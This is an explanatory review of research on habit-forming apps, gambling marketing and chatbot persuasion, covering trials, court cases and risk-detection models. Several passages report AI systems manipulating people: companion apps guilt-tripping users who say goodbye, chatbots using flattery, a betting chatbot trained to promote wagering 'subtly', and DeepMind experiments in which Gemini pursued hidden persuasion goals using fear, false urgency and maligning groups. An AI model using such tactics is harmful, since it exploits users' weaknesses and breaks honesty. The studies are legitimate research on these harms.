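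To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The paid participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Becker and Murphy's model predicts this pattern, because a smaller stock of past use makes the next hour less attractive. But habit alone is not a sign of harm, since someone paid to practise the piano for three weeks might also keep playing.

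Harm is more likely when habit combines with poor self-control, because each unplanned hour makes the next one harder to resist. The 56-minute cut led to further reductions of 19 minutes in one period and 12 in the next. If these kept shrinking at that rate, they would total about 52 minutes, so each minute people cut directly would eventually save almost another minute through weaker habits. By the same rough calculation, the 22 minutes saved by the limits would grow to about 42. Allcott and colleagues' full model puts the figure at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use of the six apps.

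Individuals varied widely around that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It estimates the cost to users at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. That is small compared with the value people get from social media, so someone can overuse an app and still be better off with it.

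The 31% figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. Offering the tool without that guidance would probably have had less effect.

The experiment shows that people use these apps more than they plan to, but it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from engagement optimisation. Web browsers accounted for 44 of the 153 minutes, and the researchers did not change how any app ranked its content.

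### Leaving a platform altogether

If much of this use is unwanted, people might feel better without it. The largest test of this is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), which covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid a random 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

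People who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations (SD) better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 SD, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review improved people's emotional state by 0.27 SD.

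These small effects do not show that feeds in general are nearly harmless, because the experiment mainly compared one app with another. Phone data showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, which could include other feeds such as TikTok. People who left Facebook spent most of their freed time on other apps.

Paying people to cut down on several apps at once had a slightly larger effect. In the 2020 experiment on limits and payments, the paid group's well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

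*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* enrolled 417 people aged 18 to 24 and offered them a one-week break from five platforms. According to Psychiatric Times' *Can Social Media Detox Affect Mental Health?* (2026), the break reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia, especially among people whose social media use was already a problem. But the break was optional, and those who took it may have expected it to help. People who join a study when they feel especially bad also tend to improve with time, even without a break.

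In all of these studies, individuals leave platforms that their friends still use. Someone who leaves alone may miss parties and jokes, so the studies may understate how much a group would benefit from leaving together. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Leonardo Bursztyn and others which found that social media has positive value for users when each is considered alone, but negative value overall once the harm to people who stay off is included. Some people may therefore keep scrolling because they fear being left out, not because they lack self-control.

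### Switching off one feature

We can learn more about design by testing a single feature. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular Netflix users to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. Those who turned it off watched 21 minutes less a day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer to start the next programme but did not wait any longer between sessions. Some viewers stopped once they had to press a button, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' suggestion that autoplay removes a chance to leave.

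It is less clear that the lost viewing was compulsive. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its convenience, and most had felt in control of their Netflix time before the study began. The researchers also excluded anyone who had already turned autoplay off, which removed the people most likely to object to it. The sample was small, and the viewing records came from accounts that participants shared with about two other people on average.

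Netflix's autoplay mostly just starts the next episode, which requires no prediction about the viewer. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that about two months of improvements to the predictions behind Netflix's recommendations raised the number of days on which people watched something by only 0.21%. The two studies used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a complaint about "the algorithm" may really be about autoplay's countdown timer. Neither study shows whether better recommendations add viewing that people value or viewing they regret.

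Endless scrolling is harder to switch off, so researchers usually interrupt it. *Can't Stop* (2026) tested a pop-up that appeared once per scrolling session and told users to take a break, and interventions that gradually disrupted the scrolling. Users could dismiss the pop-up with one tap. In earlier work that the study cites, people took an average of three and a half minutes to stop scrolling after an interruption. *SwitchTube* (2026) notes that self-control tools generally reduce screen time more when they are harder to override, and that Apple's built-in limits are easy to ignore.

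A short wait can be surprisingly effective, however. For the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), researchers recorded the social media use of 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for two weeks, then randomly assigned them to one of three interventions for four weeks:

| Intervention | When it appeared | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting six seconds, then confirming | Every time they opened an app | −36% |
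| Choosing how long to stay, with a reminder when time ran out | Every time they opened an app | −31% |
| Saying why they wanted the app and how they felt | Every fifth time | Little change |

The teenagers who had to wait six seconds opened their apps 59% less often, although each visit lasted longer. They probably did not much want the visits they gave up over such a short delay. Their satisfaction with social media did not fall, which also suggests that those visits mattered little to them. But their well-being and sense of control did not improve.

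The study had no group without an intervention, so the best comparison is with the teenagers who answered questions, whose use barely changed. The app measured only phone use, so some of the apparent reduction may be time that moved to a laptop. The researchers also could not check whether participants had connected every social media app to the one that measured their use.

### Chatbots that people like less and want more

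Chatbots raise a similar problem, though users are drawn by the conversation rather than a feed. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. In dependence, wanting can persist or grow while liking fades.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with friendly chatbots. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open language model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold ones were formal and distant. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

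People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Yet people with a warm chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. They felt less understood as the weeks passed, and their psychological and social health did not detectably improve.

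This is weaker evidence of wanting without liking than it first appears. About half of the narrowing came from people coming to like the cold chatbot more. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people often feel sad when something pleasant ends. Nobody was trying to cut down, so the trial could not measure compulsive use directly.

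Ratings from short conversations overestimated how engaging people would find a warm chatbot after a month. This finding matters more for developers because they commonly train chatbots on ratings of that kind. People also preferred moderately warm versions to the warmest.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or free choice).

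Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. Many accounts of the trial nonetheless treat this correlation as its main result. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

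In the randomised comparisons, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text, so adjusting for time removes part of the voices' effect. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

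### Goodbyes, flattery and self-described addicts

Chatbots can also be made to keep people talking when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes to six popular companion apps. Roughly two in five times, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or writing as if it were physically holding them back. In controlled chats with American adults, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye when the chatbot used these tactics as when it let them go.

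A multiple of 14 may mean only a few extra messages, because people who have said goodbye usually send very little. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people in the conversation. Some users replied only to object, but their replies would still count as a success on an engagement measure. Curiosity can work in the same way on social media. *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* includes a survey experiment in which toxic comments made people curious to see more, although what engaged them was not always good for them.

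The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so a company that uses them may increase time spent in the app but lose customers. Even so, Character.AI's account deletion screen used similar wording in 2025, warning users that they would lose "the love that we shared" along with their chats. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) opens with that quotation.

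In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot answers, each with one neutral answer and one containing a dark pattern. Participants readily spotted commercial bias, intrusive questions and false claims of authority, but often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. A smaller group recognised a pattern and accepted it anyway, because they found it comforting, convenient or fun. Participants blamed companies, the model or users, and often a mixture of these. People would probably notice less in everyday use, where they have no neutral answer for comparison.

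Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use by people who already thought they might have a problem. A common attraction was that users could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort, which the researchers call the "AI genie". They distinguish three types of addiction. In escapist roleplay, users become absorbed in stories they write with the chatbot. With a pseudosocial companion, the chatbot stands in for a friend or partner. In an epistemic rabbit hole, the user keeps asking questions and cannot stop. The strategies that people said helped them recover differed between the types, so a warning about loneliness may be useless to someone who compulsively asks questions.

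The posts describe conflict with other parts of life, failed attempts to quit and relapse, which are familiar signs of addiction. But the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the study shows that some people describe their use this way, but not how many do or whether a clinician would agree.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Questionnaires can make addiction look almost universal. In the 2020 limits experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign that the researchers associated with moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one associated with severe addiction. One of the milder signs was checking the phone immediately after waking, which over 70% did, and many of them presumably also used the phone as an alarm clock. Having a single sign is a loose standard, and most people who met it surely have no disorder.

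The scales do measure something, since people with higher scores were more eager for limits on their own use, and scores fell when people cut down. But it is hard to decide where a strong habit becomes a disorder. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder is much stricter than the scales. It requires impaired control, growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, typically for a year.

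A scale can also count distress as addiction. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Young consumers and social media* surveyed 3,445 people aged 8 to 25 and found that those with high addiction scores had much lower well-being, while the link between well-being and time spent was less clear. This could mean that the harm comes from losing control rather than from long hours. But addiction questionnaires often ask whether people use their phones to escape anxiety or personal problems, so unhappy people may score higher even if their phones didn't cause their unhappiness.

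Correlations between phone use and anxiety can also mislead because anxious people may turn to their phones for relief, phones may make people anxious, or poor sleep may cause both. The 2025 deactivation study applied standard correlational methods to its own data as well. The correlational estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions, so readers cannot correct such findings by discounting them by a fixed amount.

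Those who defend the term "addiction" argue that compulsive social media use has enough in common with recognised addictions, including loss of control, withdrawal-like symptoms and continued use despite harm, to justify diagnosis and treatment. They can point to gambling, which the DSM-5 classes as an addiction although it involves no drug. Critics reply that the studies rely on self-reports and often fail to replicate, and that many heavy users have no serious impairment apart from problems they already had. Shen and colleagues cite similar criticism of the concept of chatbot addiction.

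Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the lawsuits against platforms, quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not for the vast majority. She adds that keeping the term narrow strengthens the case against companies, because applying it to average users shifts attention from product design to individual diagnosis.

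Much of the disagreement comes from people using different definitions of addiction. Economists call a good addictive if it forms habits and people consume more of it than they planned. Social media meets this definition for many adults, as the limits experiment showed. A clinical diagnosis also requires serious harm to the person's life, which the experiment did not assess. Its estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use therefore does not mean that 31% of users are addicted.

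### Children, and effects over years

Participants in the limits experiment were 34 years old on average. The results were similar for those under 30, but nobody under 18 took part. Allcott and colleagues suggest that young people may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, in which case the adult figures would be too low for them. Young people may also gain more from social media, especially if they have few friends nearby who share their interests.

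The method treats the limit a person sets in advance as evidence of what they really want, which works less well for children. A 12-year-old may have no settled view of how much social media is good for her. If she turned down a limit, that would not show that her use was harmless. Researchers would have to judge her use by its effects on sleep, schoolwork and friendships, and some of those effects might take years to appear.

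The Danish experiment did involve teenagers, but it lasted six weeks and tested ways to reduce a habit they already had. An experiment that starts with 15-year-olds who have used TikTok since they were 11 cannot show what those four years did. Some longer-term evidence comes from Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which worsened students' mental health, according to a study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. But those students were nearly all adults, and Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

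Better evidence may come from policies that change the habits of whole peer groups at once. Australia passed a law in 2024 to keep under-16s off the major platforms, and by May 2026 at least 37 US states had restricted phones in schools. Researchers can compare children just above and below an age limit, or schools that adopted restrictions at different times. Some studies of school restrictions already report better well-being or grades, but they cannot isolate the effect of feeds because a phone ban also removes games, messages and the camera.

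## Trials and account data on online gambling

The harm from compulsive betting is easier to measure than the harm from compulsive scrolling, which mostly takes up time that is hard to value. Gamblers lose money, and the betting company records every deposit, stake and loss. But researchers see only the records a company agrees to share, so much of the evidence still comes from what gamblers report about themselves.

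### What betting companies personalise

Tabcorp, Australia's second-largest online betting company, shows each customer new offers in its app every day, based on the person's behaviour and interests and the time of year. ACMA takes this example from Databricks, the firm that supplied the data system. Many of ACMA's other examples also come from companies' own statements, so some may be exaggerated. For example, an executive at Bragg Gaming makes the vague claim that its AI delivers offers with "a nuanced understanding of player sentiment".

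From interviews with staff at Australian operators, Hing, Rockloff and colleagues (2024) found in *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* that some operators email customers to build anticipation for a big event, then text them an offer shortly before it starts. Several try to win back customers who have stopped betting. Some also sort customers into "good customers", who bet steadily for a long time, and "bad customers", who bet only when they get an offer or who win too much. Customers who show signs of problem gambling form a separate group. It was unclear how the operators changed their marketing for each group.

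Hing and colleagues also collected 678 marketing messages from 125 bettors. Half the messages contained an offer, and 95% of those offers came with bonus bets, credit that the customer has to gamble. About 12% of messages reminded the customer that a team, player or horse they had backed before was competing. Most messages therefore did not look very personal, but a company can also personalise by choosing who gets an ordinary-looking message and when, which cannot be seen in the text.

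Gambling companies can also personalise which odds they display. ACMA describes software that can set odds almost instantly on a growing range of outcomes, such as how many goals a particular player will score. Each new outcome adds another bet that the recommender system can show. Chatbots are another way to promote betting. In 2025 Sportsbet launched one that imitated an Australian football commentator, and the news site Crikey reported that the company had trained it to promote Sportsbet "subtly".

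Many companies also assign VIP managers to their biggest spenders. Hing and colleagues describe agents who recruit bettors at racetracks and sports clubs, then use free tickets, gifts and hospitality to keep them betting. These agents are one kind of affiliate, a third party that a betting company pays to bring in customers. Under the most common arrangement, an affiliate receives 25% to 40% of everything the customer ever loses. Tipsters paid this way profit when the people who follow their tips lose, and they often don't disclose the arrangement.

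### Features that keep people playing

The design of a game affects losses even if nobody sends the player an offer. Speed is the simplest example:

expected loss per hour = stake × bets per hour × house edge

The house edge is the share of each stake that the company keeps on average. On a hypothetical slot game with a $1 stake and a 4% edge, a player who spins every six seconds makes 600 bets an hour and loses $24 on average. A player who spins every three seconds loses an average of $48 an hour at the same odds. Faster play also leaves less time to think about stopping.

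A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two matching symbols with the third just above the line. In a random game, it gives no information about the next spin. In a 2009 experiment by Luke Clark and colleagues, people found near misses less pleasant than other losses but wanted to continue more after them, at least when they had chosen the winning symbol themselves. It is less certain that near misses make people play for longer. A 2020 review by Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues found little support for the idea.

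Losses presented as wins occur in games that let people bet on many lines at once. Someone who stakes 5 cents on each of 20 lines has bet $1. If one line pays 30 cents, the game may flash and play a tune even though the player has lost 70 cents. Players who see many of these results tend to overestimate how often they have won. In 2021 Britain's Gambling Commission banned celebratory effects for such losses in online slots and required each spin to take at least 2.5 seconds.

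Australia prohibits online casino games, but its betting companies sell multi-bets, which have some of the same appeal. A multi-bet combines several predictions and pays only if all come true. If the company builds a 5% margin into each prediction, a single bet returns about 95 cents per dollar on average, while a multi-bet on five independent events returns 1/1.05⁵, or about 78 cents. Multi-bets also produce near misses, since four of the five predictions often come true. Nearly half of the offers that Hing and colleagues collected promoted multi-bets.

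Video games sell something similar called loot boxes, packages of random virtual items that players buy without knowing the contents. If a $2 box has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants, getting it costs $200 on average, and 37% of players who spend $200 will still not have it. In surveys, people who spend more on loot boxes consistently score higher on measures of problem gambling. Loot boxes may lead people to gamble, or people drawn to gambling may also like loot boxes. Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark followed young adults who did not gamble and found in 2023 that those who spent money on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later. This makes it more plausible that loot boxes lead people to gamble, but a taste for risk could still explain both. The European Union is considering rules on loot box purchases.

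### A trial of opting out of marketing

To find out whether marketing makes people gamble more, researchers have to change who receives it. Rockloff and colleagues did this in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026), a trial with Australians who regularly bet on sports and races. All of them had said they would be willing to opt out of emails, texts and app notifications from every betting company they used. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to opt out and did not ask the rest. For two weeks in July and August 2023, participants reported every 48 hours how much they had bet and which of ten harms they had experienced.

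The analysis covers 227 people, 96 of whom opted out. Just over half of the participants scored in the moderate-risk or problem range on the PGSI. Hing and colleagues, who first reported the trial for the governments that funded it, give these averages for each 48-hour period, leaving out extreme values:

| Outcome | Kept receiving marketing | Opted out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets placed | 1.78 | 1.37 | −23% |
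| Money spent (Australian dollars) | 26.50 | 16.20 | −39% |
| Harms reported, out of ten | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Over two weeks, the gap in spending comes to about $72 per person.

However, the comparison is not fully random, because the researchers dropped participants in the opt-out group who did not send proof that they had opted out. Expecting this, they had assigned 60% of participants to that group and 40% to the control group. The control group began with 150 people, so about 225 must have been assigned to opt out, but only 99 sent proof.

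The opt-out group therefore lost more than half its members, while nobody in the control group had to do anything similar to stay in. The people who remained may have been better organised or less attached to betting. They may also have had fewer accounts, since someone who bets with five companies has to opt out five times. Some companies also require customers to unsubscribe from emails and texts separately. In Hing and colleagues' wider survey, people with several accounts bet more often and spent more, so losing them would make the opt-out group look more restrained.

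The 99 people who sent proof could have averaged $16.20 even if opting out had no effect. If all 225 people would have averaged $26.50, the same as the control group, the other 126 would have to average about $35. A difference that large between people who complete a chore and people who don't is possible, but it would be surprising if it explained the whole result.

The researchers could have checked this by analysing everyone in the group they were first assigned to, whether or not they opted out, or by comparing how much the two groups were betting before the trial. They did compare PGSI scores, and found that 48% of the opt-out group and 56% of the control group were at moderate risk or above. The difference was not statistically significant, but a difference in this direction would exaggerate the benefit.

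Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own betting. People who have just unsubscribed from every betting company may feel they ought to bet less, or to say they did. The gap in the number of bets was widest at the start and narrowed over the two weeks, so it is unclear how long any benefit would last. The estimates are also imprecise. On the adjusted scale used in the analysis, the true effect on spending could be from 40% to 160% of the estimate.

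Some limitations would instead make the effect of marketing look smaller than it is. For example, people who opted out could still receive messages from tipsters and other affiliates.

In the paper's abstract, opting out only "appears to be associated with" less betting and harm. The claims are much stronger in the University of Bristol's press release, *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*. In it, co-author Philip Newall says that the trial is the first to show a causal link between gambling marketing and harm in a real-world setting. He also sees no reason why advertising on television or social media would not have similar effects, though the trial tested neither. The trial best supports the conclusion that direct marketing probably increases betting and harm among regular bettors, but a trial with less attrition is needed to establish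 by how much.

### Whether targeting adds to the effect

The trial compared people who received marketing with people who received much less of it, without testing personalised offers against ordinary ones. It therefore cannot show how much of the effect comes from software choosing the offer, the customer or the moment. Opting out might have helped just as much if every customer had received the same free bet every Saturday.

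There are reasons to suspect that targeting matters. Naman Jawaid, a former gambling addict quoted in the university's press release, says companies would send him a free bet if he had not gambled for a few days. His account fits what the Australian operators said about winning back inactive customers. A free bet is also more dangerous to someone who is trying to stop than to someone who is about to bet anyway.

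The best available numbers come from the wider study by Hing and colleagues, in which 814 bettors answered up to seven short surveys over two weeks. Each additional message from a betting company was associated with more bets, more spending and more harm. The link between receiving messages and harm was more than four times as strong among people at moderate risk or above as among other bettors. Among people who had received messages, those who said most of them seemed personalised tended to bet more and report more harm than those who said some or none did.

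But nobody assigned these messages at random. Companies send more of them before weekends and big events, when people would bet more anyway, and they have more information for personalising messages to frequent customers. People who received more phone calls placed fewer bets, more likely because companies call customers who have stopped betting than because the calls put people off gambling. A text message could likewise follow a change in someone's betting instead of causing it.

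Older studies have similar problems. The systematic review *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour* cites a study in which 57% of sports bettors said direct messages had influenced them at some point. But people do not always know what influenced them, and the question did not separate targeted messages from others.

A better trial would randomly divide customers into three groups. One would get no offers, another would get standard offers at fixed times, and the third would get offers of the same number and value, but selected and timed by the company's software. The difference between the last two groups would be the effect of targeting. Betting companies have the customers and software to run such a trial, but no public research has measured this effect.

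### Using the same records to find people at risk

Betting companies that can predict which customers will respond to a free bet can also try to predict which ones have a gambling problem. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, tested this on 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. The customers completed the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), and the companies supplied the customers' account records. The researchers trained models to identify those who scored in the problem-gambling range.

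The most useful clues in the records were age, average stake, number of deposits per active day and time since the last bet. Thirty days of records worked about as well as six months, so a company would not need to wait long before acting.

Heirene and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen problem gambler than to a randomly chosen customer from the lower-risk group. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. With account records alone, the models scored 0.74 to 0.75. Adding survey answers raised the score to as much as 0.85, mostly because of two questions, which asked how many gambling accounts people had and how satisfied they were with their gambling. The first question helps because each company has records of only the bets placed with it. Nearly 60% of the bettors whom Hing and colleagues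 surveyed used more than one company.

An AUROC of 0.75 may sound high, but it allows for many mistakes. Take a hypothetical company with 10,000 customers, 1,000 of whom are problem gamblers. Suppose that it sets its model to catch 70% of them, and that risk scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width:

| AUROC | Problem gamblers flagged | Problem gamblers missed | Other customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
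|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 700 | 300 | About 3,000 | 19% |
| 0.85 | 700 | 300 | About 1,560 | 31% |

The company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more people who need help. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company does with the accounts it flags. Freezing the accounts of 3,000 people who have no problem would cause an uproar, and many would move to a competitor. Leaving them off the list for free bets would do them little harm, so even a mediocre model is good enough for choosing who should not receive an offer.

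There is little evidence that companies use models this way. Tabcorp has a system that generates daily offers and detection software from Mindway AI, a specialist supplier. The two will work against each other unless a warning from the detection software stops the offers. In Hing and colleagues' survey, people at moderate risk or above reported receiving more marketing than other bettors. Problem gamblers tend to bet a lot, so a company that sends the most offers to its most active customers will reach them even if it doesn't mean to target them.

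Companies and their suppliers claim much better detection than Heirene and colleagues achieved. In *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) list accuracy claims of more than 80%, 87% and more than 90%. They point out that if 10% of customers have a problem, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate. The 87% figure is Mindway's, and ACMA explains that it refers to cases that human experts would identify, so it measures agreement with experts and leaves out false alarms.

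These claims are hard to test because researchers and companies use different data, definitions of risk and measures of success. Ghaharian and colleagues cite a review that found 11 commercial models, some with fewer than ten behavioural markers and others with more than a hundred. They propose shared benchmarks, which would test every model on the same data and score it in the same way. Image recognition and language models have had such tests for years. A benchmark for gambling would need data from several companies, since a model that works for one brand may fail for another. It would still lack information about customers' lives. Losing $500 may be trivial for one person and mean missed rent for another, even though their betting records can look identical.

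Customers can also protect themselves by setting deposit limits, which most large betting sites offer. But Ghaharian and colleagues note that few customers use such tools, and that those who do may not be the ones who need them most. In a trial published in 2021, which included about 32,000 customers of Australian betting sites, Heirene and Sally Gainsbury sent some customers messages about deposit limits. The messages led more people to set limits, but still fewer than one in a hundred did. Those who set limits then bet less, though they may have already decided to cut down.

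Ekaterina Ivanova, Kristoffer Magnusson and Per Carlbring prompted randomly selected new customers of a Nordic gambling site to set a deposit limit. They reported in 2019 that the prompts led more customers to set limits but did not reduce average losses. People can set a limit so high that they never reach it, or move to another site once they reach it. A compulsory limit would avoid the first problem, but it would either restrict many people who gamble without harm or be too high to help many of those in trouble. A limit that covered all companies would address the second problem but require them to share customer data.

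### Whether a compulsive gambler can consent to profiling

Companies usually defend personalised marketing by saying that the customer agreed to it. An English lawsuit has tested whether that agreement is legally valid. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, lost large sums with Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. He argued that the company had unlawfully tracked him, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing, and that this made him gamble and lose more.

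In January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. He had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but the judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. According to *RTM v Bonne Terre*, an account of the case by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, she accepted that he had the legal capacity to consent and that he "wanted the direct marketing material", perhaps even craved it. But she did not think wanting it was enough for consent, a view that recalls Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

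The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in April 2026. The test of consent is objective, according to the official summary of the judgment, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). A company has to show that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and whether he was vulnerable is irrelevant to consent.

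The practical argument for this approach is that a company cannot know what its customers are thinking, and under the High Court's test it could find out years later that a ticked box had never counted as consent. But the Court of Appeal went further and held that consent does not depend on whether the company knew, or should have known, that the customer was a problem gambler. Both Sky Betting and Gaming and the data protection regulator had argued that such knowledge was relevant. As the law stands, correctly flagging a customer as a problem gambler would not invalidate their consent to marketing.

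The Court of Appeal also held that the judge had not been entitled to find that the company used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, and that profiling him for marketing was not necessarily unlawful. It sent the case back to the High Court. None of these rulings establishes how much the marketing added to his losses. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that RTM received permission in September 2026 to appeal on some of his grounds, and the listed issues include whether consent has a subjective element.

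Gamblers have had no more success in arguing that betting companies should have stepped in to stop them. Luke Ashton, a Betfair customer, died in April 2021. His family sued the company for negligence, but the High Court dismissed the claim in November 2026. Andrews (2026), in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*, reports that the evidence did not establish that Ashton had a gambling disorder. Andrews writes for 3VB, a barristers' chambers whose members represented Betfair. The judge held that a company has a duty to prevent psychiatric injury only if the injury is foreseeable. For that, the company would probably have to know of a diagnosis, or the customer's behaviour would have to be extreme enough to show a total lack of control.

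One of the judge's reasons for rejecting a wider duty was that companies struggle to identify customers at risk. Heirene and colleagues' results support this reasoning, at least for models that use only account records. But the industry advertises detection rates of 80% to 90%, which are harder to reconcile with his argument, and without independent benchmarks a court has little basis for deciding which figures to believe.

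## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Conversations with chatbots leave transcripts, so researchers can read every argument and tactic. They can also change a chatbot's instructions and see how other people respond to the new version. By contrast, a betting company's records show what a customer did after an offer, but not what the customer thought of it.

Researchers cannot tell from a change of mind alone what kind of influence produced it. A chatbot could move someone ten points towards supporting a policy by giving her a good argument or by frightening her. To tell these apart, researchers can count the manipulative tactics in the transcripts and check whether people move further when the chatbot uses more of them. They can also remove one element of the chatbot's messages, such as the facts, or tell people the chatbot's purpose in advance, and see whether it still changes their minds.

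### Google DeepMind's experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) counted manipulative tactics. They define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They add that in rational persuasion the persuader's goal is not hidden.

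Under this definition, manipulation always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect people's ability to decide for themselves. It causes "outcome harm" only if it works and leaves the person worse off. The researchers could not ethically inflict real harm, so they used changes in beliefs and small choices about money as a substitute for outcome harm.

They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investments and health supplements in each of the UK, the US and India. Each study had the same steps:

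1. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to read cards that favoured one side. Another third had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side and instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to the same model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
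3. Participants rated their view again, then decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person, casting doubt on the person's own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency.

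The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts. The first three rows cover only people who began on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Read cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Changed sides on an investment | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
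| Donated bonus money to a campaign group | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Invested bonus money | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The chatbots changed many more minds about policies and investments than the cards did. Behaviour changed less, and the differences in donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant. On supplements, the chatbot that was not instructed to manipulate did no better than the cards. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and less knowledgeable, and the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually convincing.

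How often a chatbot used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it moved people. In the policy conversations, the chatbot instructed to manipulate used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the other, but the two did not differ significantly in how many people they moved on policy. The chatbot instructed to manipulate did change more minds about supplements and strengthen more people's existing preference for an investment.

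Individual tactics also had mixed results. People were less likely to be persuaded when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. A chatbot may use fear more when someone is already resisting, so this result does not prove that fear backfires.
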